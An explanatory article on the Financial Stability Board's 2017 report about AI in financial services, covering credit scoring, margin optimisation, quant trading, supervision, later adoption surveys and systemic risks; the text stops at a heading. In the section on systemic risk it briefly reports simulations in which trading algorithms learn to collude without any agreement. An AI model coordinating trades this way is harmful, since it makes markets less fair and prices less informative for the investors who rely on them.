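# The Financial Stability Board's 2017 report on artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services

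## What is the report, and who wrote it?

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* is a report published on 1 November 2017 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their work on financial stability. Financial stability is the financial system's ability to withstand shocks without disruption severe enough to harm the real economy. The report's drafters surveyed how banks, insurers, investment funds and public supervisors were using artificial intelligence (AI), and asked whether that use could endanger the financial system as a whole. They wrote before generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) came into wide use, and "AI" in the report mostly means statistical models that classify, predict and price.

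### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB grew out of the financial crisis of 2007–9. According to Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), it succeeded the Financial Stability Forum after the 2009 London summit of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies, with a wider mandate. Under its 2012 charter, the FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and the international bodies that set standards for them.

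According to the FSB's (2017) press release, the board at the time brought together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, groups of regulators from each part of finance, and committees of central bank experts. Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, chaired the board. Its secretariat is in Basel, at the Bank for International Settlements.

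The FSB cannot make law. It has no founding treaty and describes itself as a coordinating body whose policies are not legally binding. Members commit to carrying out agreed policies through their own national procedures. The board's influence comes from its membership, since the officials who agree on a policy are largely the ones with authority to put it into effect. The 2017 report is an analysis and, unlike much of the FSB's output, sets no standard for members to adopt.

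### From FinTech to AI

The FSB's work on AI grew out of its work on "FinTech", its term for technology-enabled innovation with a material effect on financial services. Shively and Reidy, in *FSB Eyeing Global Stability of FinTech Companies*, trace the FinTech work to a letter of 22 February 2016, in which Carney told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the FSB would assess the systemic implications of such innovation. In Tokyo the next month, FSB members discussed a framework for categorising the new technologies and assessing their effect on stability. In its account of that discussion, the FSB (2016) named only one technology, the distributed ledger, which is the kind of shared database that Bitcoin runs on.

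Germany, which held the G20 presidency in 2017, then asked the FSB to identify the FinTech issues that mattered most for stability. In *The Promise of FinTech*, a speech in Wiesbaden that January, Carney (2017) said the board started from the premise that "there is nothing new under the sun". This meant regulators should treat similar activities alike when they create the same risks, no matter who carries them out or how new they are. Carney listed machine learning among the technologies that could enable rapid change, along with mobile telephones, fast computers and cryptography.

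The FSB answered the German request with *Financial Stability Implications from FinTech*, published on 27 June 2017. A separate team, the FinTech Issues Group, wrote it. Carolyn Wilkins of the Bank of Canada chaired the group, according to Markets Media's *FSB Issues FinTech Concerns*. The group found no compelling risks to financial stability from FinTech at that time. It listed ten issues for authorities to watch and gave priority to three: reliance on outside suppliers, cyber risk, and risks to the wider financial system. A two-page annex gave "initial findings" on AI from work still under way. The November report presents that work in full.

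### How the team worked

Members of the FSB's Financial Innovation Network drafted the report. The network's task, according to the FSB's web page *Financial Innovation*, is to look at FinTech from the perspective of financial stability. Its chair was John Schindler, then an associate director at the US Federal Reserve Board. The 2026 version of *Financial Innovation* lists him as Secretary General of the FSB. *FinTech* (Schindler, 2017), a set of slides from a talk on 29 March 2017, shows that AI was still a small part of the subject. Machine learning gets one slide, in a series that includes cash machines, digital currencies, online lending and crowdfunding.

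The network held a workshop on AI in San Francisco on 4 April, six days after that talk, and another in Basel on 27 June, the day the FinTech report came out. According to the FSB, the participants included seven financial institutions, six AI firms, three large technology firms and two industry organisations, from North America, Europe and Asia. Half of these eighteen organisations were technology companies, and many of them presumably had products to sell to the others. Drafters and secretariat staff also talked privately with firms in various countries, and drew on academic research, industry and government reports, and work in progress at member institutions.

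Annex C of the report lists 23 drafters, including Schindler. They came from authorities in nine jurisdictions, the European Securities and Markets Authority and the FSB's secretariat. Most worked for central banks or market regulators, in jobs ranging from payment systems to data science. None came from an authority in Germany or mainland China, although the drafters name both as places where insurers had been especially quick to adopt AI.

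The team called the report "necessarily a horizon-scanning piece" because many applications were new and data on adoption were scarce. Horizon-scanning means looking for developments that may matter later, before anyone can measure them well. The drafters had conversations, examples and some industry figures, but no systematic count of which firms used which models for which decisions, so they could describe how a danger might arise but not estimate how likely or how large it was. The FSB had acknowledged the same difficulty in June, when it limited its FinTech analysis to "conceivable benefits and risks" and said their probability was hard to gauge. The many sentences with "may" and "could" in the 2017 report are best read literally, as claims that something is possible.

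### What the drafters meant by AI

The FSB team defined AI as the study and building of computer systems that can do work that once required human intelligence. Because this definition depends on what people used to do, it covers many techniques. Machine learning is one part of AI, which the team described as a way of designing algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for solving a problem, that improve automatically through experience with little or no human intervention. They based this description on the work of two computer scientists, Arthur Samuel, who wrote about a checkers program in 1959, and Tom Mitchell, who wrote a textbook on machine learning in 1997.

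Some AI, such as programs that reason by formal logic, is not machine learning. Much financial automation is not machine learning either. In the 1990s traders already used software to spread a large order over time, but most of those programs followed fixed rules. The report distinguishes them from newer algorithms that adjust themselves to financial data and news.

Machine learning methods differ in how much of the data people must label beforehand. In supervised learning, at least some of the training examples have labels. In the report's example, some transactions are labelled as fraudulent and others as genuine. The algorithm derives a general rule from these and applies it to the unlabelled transactions. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels, and the algorithm looks for groups of similar observations. For example, a security may trade too rarely to have a reliable market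 price. If an algorithm can group it with similar securities, their prices help to value it.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm chooses an action, receives feedback, perhaps from a person, and adjusts its later choices. The report's definition includes examples from robotics, game theory and self-driving cars, but none from finance. A financial example would be a program that sells a large block of shares in pieces and is scored on the price it gets.

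Deep learning is defined by its technique and can be used with any of these methods. It uses artificial neural networks, which process data in successive layers and are inspired by the structure of the brain. By 2017, it had produced its most striking results with images and language. The FSB suggests that an investor might use it to count the cars in a shop's car park from a satellite photograph and estimate the shop's sales.

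Models usually perform either classification or regression. Classification assigns an item to the category the model calculates to be most probable. It might label a broker's research note "bullish" or "bearish", or estimate a credit rating for a company that has none. Regression estimates a value on a continuous scale, such as the price of an option. Classification was far more common in practice.

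### Correlation and cause

According to the report, the patterns that machine learning finds are "merely correlations, some of which are unrecognisable to the human eye". In the report's example, machine learning could predict whether a company's debt will count as investment grade or as riskier "high yield" debt a year from now, but it would probably not be the tool for working out what had driven the level of bond yields.

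The difference matters because predicting an outcome and changing it require different knowledge. A model might detect that companies that start paying their suppliers late tend to lose their credit rating within the year. An investor can use that pattern whether late payment causes the downgrade or only accompanies it. A regulator learns very little from it about whether a rule on prompt payment would prevent downgrades. Neither of them can tell from the pattern when it will stop holding, for example because interest rates have moved outside the range in the training data.

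The FSB became more cautious about causation within a few months. In its June annex, it wrote that AI applications could help firms and supervisors "better understand causal relationships". In November it said only that economists were increasingly using machine learning, together with other tools and expert knowledge, to understand complex relationships. Citing the economist Susan Athey, it also suggested combining machine learning with human judgment where causes are in question. The limit the FSB places on machine learning's ability to establish causes is somewhat too strong as an absolute statement, since researchers do build machine learning into methods of causal inference. But those methods get their causal content from an experiment or from assumptions that a person supplies, and a lender's default-prediction model normally has neither.

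### Why firms were adopting AI

Many of the techniques were old by 2017. The drafters date neural networks to the 1960s and recall that funding for AI then dried up for more than a decade, partly because computing power and data were lacking. They explain the revival in a similar way to the network's chair, Schindler, who had already written about it. In *FinTech and Financial Innovation*, a draft adapted from a speech for the Central Bank of Brazil, Schindler (2016) asked why financial firms were only then applying technologies that had existed for some time. The draft attributed the timing to supply and demand factors that happened to coincide. Schindler (2017) kept that explanation in the August 2017 version.

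On the supply side, the FSB points to faster processors, cheaper hardware and storage, better algorithms, and cloud services, which let firms rent computing power instead of buying machines. Finance could also borrow tools from other industries. For example, software that helps a search engine distinguish the Ford Motor Company from fording a river can also pick out news about a listed company.

Finance had plenty of data for such tools to work on. Electronic trading platforms produced structured market data, retail credit scores had spread since the 1980s, and computers had been able to read news feeds since the 1990s. Because markets were computerised, algorithms could also place orders directly, in many cases with minimal human involvement.

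Demand for AI came from profit, competition and regulation. Firms hoped to cut costs, manage risk better and raise productivity. They also feared falling behind, and the drafters describe "arms races" in which a firm adopts AI because its rivals have, sometimes for the sake of reputation, adding the word "hype" in brackets. Firms also had to report more data, prove that they had executed clients' trades on the best terms, and check for money laundering, and they wanted cheaper ways to meet these regulatory requirements. Supervisors had their own reason to adopt AI because they had larger and faster-growing datasets to examine.

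This list does not include customers. In June the FSB had put changing consumer preferences first among the drivers of FinTech, especially younger people's taste for speed and convenience. The November report describes demand from institutions instead, which fits a technology that customers often don't see. Institutional demand also raises the question of financial stability. The FSB notes that as vendors sell ready-made tools and data more cheaply, the risks from many firms using the same information and techniques could grow.

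### The order of the analysis

The report begins with how the tools are used, because their effect on stability depends on which tools make which decisions, how fast, for what financial purpose and with how much human involvement. It groups the uses into dealings with customers, internal operations, trading and portfolio management, and regulatory compliance and supervision. It then covers effects on particular markets, on institutions, and on consumers and investors, which are close to the concerns of microprudential supervision, the oversight of individual firms' soundness. After that it covers the financial system as a whole, the macroprudential level, including market concentration, trading behaviour and the links through which a shock can spread. The two levels need separate treatment because the same practice can have opposite effects on them. For example, a trading strategy that diversifies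 one fund's risk may add to everybody's risk once hundreds of funds follow it. This division, and the practice of setting possible benefits next to possible risks, come from the framework of the June report.

Annex A covers legal questions such as privacy, discrimination and liability. Annex B is a single page on ethics, mostly about bias and industry initiatives, and the main text's passage on credit scoring refers readers to it. Annex B also cites *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI systems more capable than humans, and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates as signatories of the letter, but *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, the 2015 announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Hawking and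 Musk but not Gates. The report's analysis of financial stability draws on neither the book nor the letter, and the dangers it describes come from many firms using ordinary models at the same time.

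## Where did the report find AI in use in finance, and how much of it?

By 2017 financial firms were using machine learning with customers, in back offices, on trading desks and in compliance departments, mostly to assist staff rather than replace them. The FSB judged that firms used AI more widely than other FinTech inventions such as distributed ledgers, and that its use in fraud detection, capital optimisation and portfolio management was growing rapidly. The FSB had much better evidence of how firms used AI than of how much they used it.

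### Customers: scoring people with no credit history

A lender has to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Traditional credit scores are based on the applicant's payment record with financial institutions, and in some markets a person with too short a record gets no score. People without a score often can't get the loans they need to build a record.

Lenders were trying to assess people without a credit history by using other data, including phone and text-message use, social media activity, online payments and whether people paid their utility bills on time. For example, a shopkeeper may never have had a loan but may have paid a phone bill on time for five years and receive most takings online. A lender can train a model on similar data from past customers whose repayment history it knows. The model estimates how closely punctual bill payments and steady takings are associated with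 repaying a loan, and the lender applies that estimate to the shopkeeper. The FSB described one firm that had taken its methods to China, where most borrowers had no credit score, and another in London that looked for errors in applications that lenders had rejected. The FSB wrote that wider access to credit could help economies where few people can borrow, but could lead to an unsustainable rise in debt in countries with deep credit markets.

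A model can also discriminate by race or gender when the lender has given it neither. If nine out of ten residents of a district belong to an ethnic minority, an applicant's address is a good guide to ethnicity, and shopping habits or phone use may improve the guess. Deleting the ethnicity column from the data therefore changes little. According to the FSB, consumer groups had pointed out that the tools can arrive at combinations of characteristics that "simply predict race or gender". Fair-lending laws in many countries forbid lenders to consider either.

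Past lending practices can also bias the training data. If lenders used to charge minority borrowers higher interest, more of those borrowers will have struggled to repay, and a model trained on their records will rate similar applicants as riskier. The prediction may be statistically accurate and still continue the unequal treatment, because lenders charge riskier applicants more interest. To check for this, a lender needs to know the race or gender of at least a sample of borrowers, which many lenders don't record.

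Applicants may find such decisions hard to challenge because it is difficult to explain why a complex model produced a particular score. Annex A of the report cites Article 11 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation for a right to an explanation, but the words it quotes come from Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble. The FSB notes in a footnote that scholars disagreed about whether the regulation created such a right.

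The FSB added that nobody had yet proved that machine learning assesses creditworthiness better than traditional scoring, and that data on how the new models perform across financial cycles were scarce. Loans can take years to go bad, and a model built on data from a recovery has not been tested in a recession. Rejected applicants also make the comparison harder, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. A lender can show fairly quickly that a new model is faster and can score more people, but neither advantage makes it more accurate.

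The use of these models has grown since. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board's update of the 2017 report, says that lenders increasingly use machine learning to supplement traditional scores, and that some UK firms have begun to replace those scores for personal loans such as car finance. "Open banking", which lets customers share their account data with other firms, has given the models more data. The update also says that machine learning predicts default better and may help people with little credit history. But the surveys it cites for this measure how many lenders use the models, which doesn't establish either benefit, since a lender may adopt a model because it is cheaper or because competitors have one.

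Insurers were using similar methods to set prices from driving data and to estimate repair costs after car accidents. Chatbots were at an earlier stage in 2017, with many still being tested. Most of those in use gave balances, sent alerts or answered simple questions.

### Operations: posting less margin

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A bank that enters one often has to post initial margin, which is collateral that protects the other side if the bank defaults. The bank must fund this collateral for as long as the contract lasts, and the "margin valuation adjustment" is an estimate of that funding cost. Rules introduced after the financial crisis required more margin, so banks had more reason to economise on it.

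They can do so because margin usually depends on the net risk of all the contracts between a bank and one counterparty. Suppose a bank has a contract with dealer A that gains when interest rates rise, and an equally large contract with dealer B that gains when they fall. The bank has no overall exposure to interest rates, but if each contract requires $10 million of margin, it has to post $20 million, because neither dealer takes account of the contract with the other.

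The FSB listed three ways to reduce the total margin. The bank can transfer its contract with dealer B to dealer A, if both dealers agree, which is called novation. The two contracts then offset each other and the margin falls to roughly nothing. The bank can also add two half-sized contracts that cancel each other out, one with A that gains when rates fall and one with B that gains when they rise. This leaves its overall position unchanged but halves its net risk with each dealer, which halves the margin to $10 million. Finally, when the bank hedges a new position, it can place the hedge with the same dealer so that the margin never builds up.

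A person can work out the best way to allocate two contracts on paper, but there are about 95 trillion ways to allocate twenty contracts among five dealers, and a large bank has far more contracts than that. Each transfer or new trade also has a cost. The algorithm searches these options, and the FSB cited two techniques for doing so. A genetic algorithm starts with many random packages of trades, calculates the margin for each, keeps the best, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. Particle swarm optimisation, modelled on flocks of birds and schools of fish, moves a set of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. The FSB wrote that machine learning "finds the best combination", which is too strong, since these searches usually find a good answer without proving that it is the best. They are also closer to optimisation than to learning from examples. The bank still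 saves by posting less margin, but this leaves less to cover losses if it fails.

It is unclear how many banks used AI this way in 2017. The FSB wrote that AI "could assist" with margin and that research suggested work was under way. The only figure it gave for capital optimisation was a saving of 5 to 15 per cent in risk-weighted assets. These are a bank's assets adjusted for riskiness, and they determine how much capital it must hold, so a bank that cuts them by 10 per cent needs 10 per cent less capital for the same business. The figure comes from a 2012 paper by the consultancy McKinsey, based on what banks said about their own optimisation programmes, and is evidence that banks wanted to economise on capital before the new tools arrived. The FSB did not attribute the savings to machine learning.

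Some uses of AI were already in operation. One investment bank's stress-testing models produced more than three million calculations a night, and the bank used unsupervised learning to find the few that looked wrong because of faulty data or a quirk in the computation. It used machine learning here to check another model's output, not to make financial decisions.

### Trading: the search for signals

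Fund managers used machine learning mainly to look for signals, which are measurable facts that help predict a price or its volatility. A researcher might collect ten years of news stories and share prices, train a model on the first eight years to predict each share's return over the following week, and then test it on the last two years, which were not used in training. If the predictions still hold, and the expected profit exceeds the cost of trading, the fund can use them. Funds especially wanted signals whose profits did not rise and fall with those of other strategies.

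A large purchase pushes up the price the buyer pays, and the FSB cited an estimate that the most active systematic funds lose as much as two-thirds of their trading gains to such effects. Some firms therefore used machine learning to time their orders as well. Trading signals also lose value as other investors discover them, and some signals are false. In April 2013, trading algorithms reacted to a fraudulent tweet about explosions at the White House, and prices moved in markets from shares to commodities.

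The heaviest users of AI were quantitative ("quant") funds, which invest by systematic rules and are mostly hedge funds. Many of these funds told the FSB that they were uncomfortable automating a model whose predictions they could not understand. But at least one fund ran automatically, generating trillions of random trading "genes" and producing new ones from the best-performing 0.01 per cent.

The FSB reported that quant funds managed about $1 trillion, compared with more than $40 trillion in mutual funds worldwide. Their share of trades rose from 13 per cent in 2013 to 27 per cent in 2016, according to figures from the research firm Tabb Group, which the FSB cited from the *Wall Street Journal*. A fund that buys and sells many times a day accounts for far more trades than its assets would suggest. Neither figure measures the use of AI, because quant funds had used other statistical methods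 for decades, and the FSB thought that machine learning probably drove only a small share of their trades.

The report estimated that funds relying purely on AI managed about $10 billion, or one per cent of the quant total, and were growing rapidly. The estimate came from one conversation between the FSB's secretariat and an investor who specialised in such funds and had an interest in the sector's growth. The FSB explained that it had no better figure because firms guard their methods and disagree about what counts as machine learning, and because a human trader may act on a model's output without the trade appearing as automated.

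### Compliance and supervision

RegTech is technology that firms use to comply with regulation, and SupTech is technology that public authorities use to supervise them. When a bank checks a new customer's identity, machine learning can compare the photographs on identity documents and give each applicant a risk score, so that staff run full background checks only on applicants with high scores. Other firms were using language software to monitor traders' emails and calls. The FSB quoted a consultancy's forecast that the RegTech market would grow by 76 per cent a year to reach $6.45 billion by 2020. The forecast covered all compliance technology, so it gives little indication of how much AI was in use.

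The most developed example of SupTech came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which used machine learning to help decide which investment advisers to examine. Staff started with the figures and text that advisers report to the agency. Unsupervised algorithms sorted the text into themes and counted negative words, then picked out advisers whose reporting was unusual. Unusual reporting can be innocent, for example when an adviser has an uncommon line of business, so staff fed these results into another algorithm along with the outcomes of past examinations. That algorithm estimated which kinds of unusual reporting had accompanied real problems and predicted the risk at each adviser.

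The method has the same gap in its data as credit scoring. The SEC has examination results only for advisers it chose to examine, just as a lender has repayment records only for people who got loans. If examiners had neglected some kind of misconduct in the past, the algorithm would have few examples of it to learn from.

SEC staff said that machine learning was five times better than random selection at finding language in filings that merited a referral to enforcement. The figure comes from a speech by an SEC official and applies to the text analysis of filings, not to the two-stage model for advisers. If one filing in a hundred contained such language, a random selection of a hundred would include one on average, and the algorithm's selection would include five, leaving 95 false alarms. The FSB did not say how common such language was, so the real number of false alarms is unknown. Random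 selection is also a weak comparison, because an experienced examiner would presumably do better than chance too.

Other authorities were mostly experimenting. The Bank of Italy used Twitter posts to estimate how far depositors trusted their banks, and compared the result with predictions from a bank funding model. Singapore's monetary authority was exploring ways to rank reports of suspicious transactions, many of which banks file only to protect themselves. Australia's securities regulator had used machine learning to find misleading marketing, including marketing by unlicensed accountants who gave financial advice. Quebec's markets regulator had successfully tested an algorithm that sorted free-text entries in derivatives data, and was building alerts for trades that broke the rules on mandatory clearing.

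### How much AI do firms use now?

The evidence was still poor in 2024. The Financial Stability Board's update that year found that adoption had increased considerably, but noted that many of the highest figures came from voluntary surveys of mainly large firms. In a US survey covering the whole economy in June 2024, only 4.7 per cent of firms said they used any of five AI technologies to produce goods or services. The rate in finance was higher, but still below 6.7 per cent. Some financial firms may also have exaggerated their use of AI to avoid appearing behind.

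The best continuous series on AI use in finance comes from the UK, where the Bank of England and a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, have surveyed the industry four times. Their latest results appeared on 26 October 2026 in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded used AI. The figure was 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022.

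The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The regulators warned against direct comparison because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Only 118 firms answered in 2024, according to Tech Monitor, and the 2026 survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The figures also depend on what counts as adoption. The Financial Stability Board put adoption in the 2022 survey at 72 per cent by adding the 14 per cent of firms planning to use the technology to the 58 per cent already using it. A firm also counts as a user whether it has one model or a thousand, so the headline figure doesn't measure what share of loans or trades depends on AI.

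Generative AI accounts for much of the recent change. The Financial Stability Board reported that by 2024 it had given firms new ways to summarise documents, retrieve information, transcribe calls, write marketing material and generate computer code. Firms were also testing chatbots based on large language models, which can handle much more complicated conversations than the chatbots of 2017. Code generation could spread the older uses too, since a small lender that could never afford a team of engineers may now be able to build its own fraud or credit model. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17 per cent of uses. DIGIT found that in 2026 generative AI made up 56 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported. The categories differ slightly, but that alone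 is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The 2026 survey also covered AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80 per cent had deployed them, most often for office work and coding. When asked how they used agents, 80 per cent of respondents said they used them to support human decisions, 46 per cent had agents that could act within fixed rules, and only 2 per cent had given an agent broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

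Large trading firms were similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on *Financial Times* reporting. Some of their trades may still be automated. The automated funds in the 2017 report relied on narrower algorithms, which a survey question about agents may not capture.

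## How did the report think AI could endanger the financial system?

The FSB warned of four kinds of risk: dependence on a few suppliers, links between firms that share data and models, decisions that nobody can explain, and optimisation that reduces firms' protection against losses.

### A few suppliers for many firms

Once a technology company has paid for computers, data and engineers, it can serve its hundredth bank far more cheaply than its first. The FSB also listed reasons for banks to choose a supplier that other banks use, including reputation, scale and compatibility with other systems. It thought one supplier or a handful could come to dominate the market. If such a supplier went bankrupt or had a serious technical failure, many institutions could lose the same service at once.

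The harm from losing a service would depend on what it did. Losing a tool that drafts marketing emails is a nuisance. But if a hundred banks lose the software that screens payments for fraud, each must either hold payments back or let them through unchecked. If most hold them back, households and companies can't pay each other.

Financial supervisors may have little power to prevent this, because they do not oversee many of the suppliers. The FSB added that some suppliers might not know financial law, and that rules on outsourcing might not exist or be misunderstood.

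The FSB was less sure how AI would affect concentration among financial firms. New companies might use AI to offer single services that used to come from large banks, which would make each large bank less important to the system. A large bank that the public already trusts might also use AI to gain market share. The FSB found the overall effect "difficult to assess". Concentration can also shift from financial firms to their suppliers. For example, if twenty new lenders take business from one big bank but all rent the same credit model, lending looks less concentrated but has a new single point of failure.

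The best later evidence on suppliers is about generative AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: specialised chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and the applications people use. Chips are the most concentrated layer. A bank can depend on a company in a lower layer without having a contract with it. For example, it might buy applications from two rival software firms that use the same model in the same cloud. Large technology companies increasingly operate in several layers and sell products from them together, which makes it harder for customers to switch.

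The FSB took its most detailed figures from the Bank of England's surveys. Outside suppliers implemented 33 per cent of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. When firms named their main suppliers of models, the top three made up 44 per cent of those named, up from 18 per cent. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of the cloud market. Dependence on outside suppliers was growing, as the FSB had expected, but firms rated only about 16 per cent of the uses those suppliers implemented as highly material to their business.

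A supplier's failure also does less damage if financial firms can switch quickly. Firms can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines instead of relying on the large model and cloud companies, but they still need chips to do so. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were studying in depth how easily firms could change suppliers.

It also cited a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volume, the volatility of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors relied on one service for its absence to show up in market data, though that is far less serious than a market that stops working.

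### Many firms, one reaction

The FSB wrote that if many institutions rely on the same data and algorithms, a shock to the data could affect them as if they were "a single node" in a network, even if they were thousands of legally separate firms. New data sources can also create links that nobody planned. For example, if lenders and hedge funds both use sales figures from the same online retailer, an error in those figures can affect loans and share prices at once.

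The false White House tweet of April 2013 shows how shared data can have this effect. The trading algorithms that reacted to it could have had different designs and owners and still responded to the same false news. The FSB acknowledged that people make such mistakes too, but thought automation could spread the effects faster and more widely. The incident is weaker evidence for the FSB's larger concern, that traders would adopt similar machine-learning strategies because those strategies were profitable, and then amplify shocks by trading together. The FSB said there was "no evidence of this occurring to date".

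A simple calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from the 2017 report, shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose each of *n* firms makes a net trade every day, positive if it buys and negative if it sells. Each firm's trade has an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, which measures its typical size. The correlation between any two firms' trades is *r*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average trade is then

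(1/n²) × [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

and its standard deviation is the square root of this, s√(r + (1 − r)/n). The table gives the results for 100 firms, with the combined trade calculated for *s* = $10 million. The last column shows how many unrelated firms would produce an average that varied as much.

| Correlation (*r*) | Standard deviation of the average trade | Standard deviation of the combined trade | Equivalent number of unrelated firms |
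|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10*s* | $100 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.33*s* | $330 million | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71*s* | $711 million | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00*s* | $1,000 million | 1 |

When trades are unrelated, most purchases and sales cancel out. At a correlation of only 0.1, the combined trade is more than three times as large as when trades are unrelated, and at 0.5 the hundred firms behave like two unrelated firms. Adding more firms hardly helps, because only the second term in the formula shrinks as *n* grows.

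Firms can end up making the same trades because they copy each other, or because they separately draw the same conclusion from the same information. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested copying in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private hint that was right 70 per cent of the time and could see earlier trades. Traders herd when they follow the crowd regardless of their own hint.

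Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four large language models. The models followed their hints in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They ignored their hints, making the same trade or no trade whatever the hint, in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals. When the models did trade regardless of their hints, they went against the crowd.

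This result is reassuring about copying, but it is little evidence about shared data, because the experiment gave each trader a separate hint. If a hundred funds subscribe to the same data feed, they all get the same hint, and models that follow it will all buy at the same moment. Hansen and Lee note that their definition of herding is narrower than the concern about common models.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied that concern in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and recorded what each would trade. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how similar the rest was across models. About half of the remaining variance was common to the models, which implies a correlation close to the 0.5 in the table.

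More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds in real markets, spreading business among several AI suppliers would add little diversity. But the result comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Some of the similarity may also be sensible, since good traders given the same facts should often agree.

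Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds, mixing language-model traders with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of language models rose. In another version, every model received eight comments each round saying that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline.

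The simulation shows that the same models can steady or destabilise a market, depending on their information. The test was extreme because the false comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told the models to trade on the lower value. A real market would probably include some investors with better information who could profit from the mistake.

Other simulations give conflicting results on how language models trade. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most models kept prices near the asset's true value and produced weaker bubbles than people do, although their final portfolios were more alike than people's. The AI traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) behaved more like people, and *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with such traders will form a bubble. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From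 Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether herding increases under stress, when it would matter most.

In 2025 the Financial Stability Board still saw "little empirical evidence" that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes. But few authorities collect data on this, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

The FSB also said that trading programs might collude. Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement-learning algorithms coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. In principle, programs can do this without an agreement. If two programs trade heavily on the same information, they move the price against themselves and both earn less. Through trial and error, each may learn that it earns more by trading less, as long as the other does the same. Competition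 law often depends on proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the programs to cooperate. Such collusion would make markets less fair and prices less informative, but it is less closely connected to financial crises than simultaneous selling is.

### Decisions nobody can explain

A firm may accept a model it can't interpret because it performs better than an interpretable one. The FSB noted that many models in 2017 had been trained on data from a period of low volatility, and might not suggest the right actions in a crisis. Suppose share prices never fell by more than 2 per cent in a day in the data used to train a fund's model. On a day when they fall by 7 per cent, the model will still produce an answer, but the fund's staff can't tell whether it is any good because they can't interpret the model.

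The FSB worried that many firms would, as a precaution, use manual "kill switches" to turn off their automated systems at the same time. Some of those systems would have been placing buy orders that sellers needed, so prices could fall further once the systems stopped. Firms might then wait for each other before turning their systems back on. The FSB saw this as a reason to have circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

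Opaque models also make supervision harder, because their interactions are difficult to predict and the cause of a crash may be impossible to find. Without data on who uses AI, people may also blame it for price movements it didn't cause.

The concern about training data from calm periods is less pressing now that newer models can learn from the market turmoil of March 2020, but the next crisis may not resemble that one. A variation on Hansen and Lee's experiment shows that models can fail unexpectedly. The original hints were white for good news and blue for bad. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions, apparently because they had absorbed the usual meanings of those colours. A firm that had tested them only with white and blue would have had no warning. There is less evidence on kill switches, which the Financial Stability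 Board again mentioned only as a possibility in 2024.

When an opaque model loses money, it may also be unclear who has to pay. The FSB asked whether a firm that trades with another company's software is solely responsible for the losses, or whether someone could bring a claim against the developer. Several regulators held that final responsibility always lies with the regulated firm, but this doesn't settle whether a bank can recover the money from its supplier. Annex A also raises the question of how far people may rely on an expert system's advice. The FSB linked this uncertainty to financial stability because of the cost of allocating losses, including the cost of litigation. In a crisis, lenders might also avoid a firm if they couldn't tell how much of a loss it would bear.

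Annex A attributes a quotation about a right to an explanation to Article 11 of the General Data Protection Regulation, but the quotation comes from Recital 71. Article 11 covers cases in which an organisation doesn't need to know who a person is. Article 22, the binding provision on automated decisions, gives people safeguards such as human intervention and the chance to contest a decision, but does not mention an explanation. The annex also wrongly cites Article 24 for limits on using sensitive data in such decisions, which are in Article 22. One of its notes cites better support for a right to an explanation in Articles 13 to 15, which require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

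### Thinner buffers

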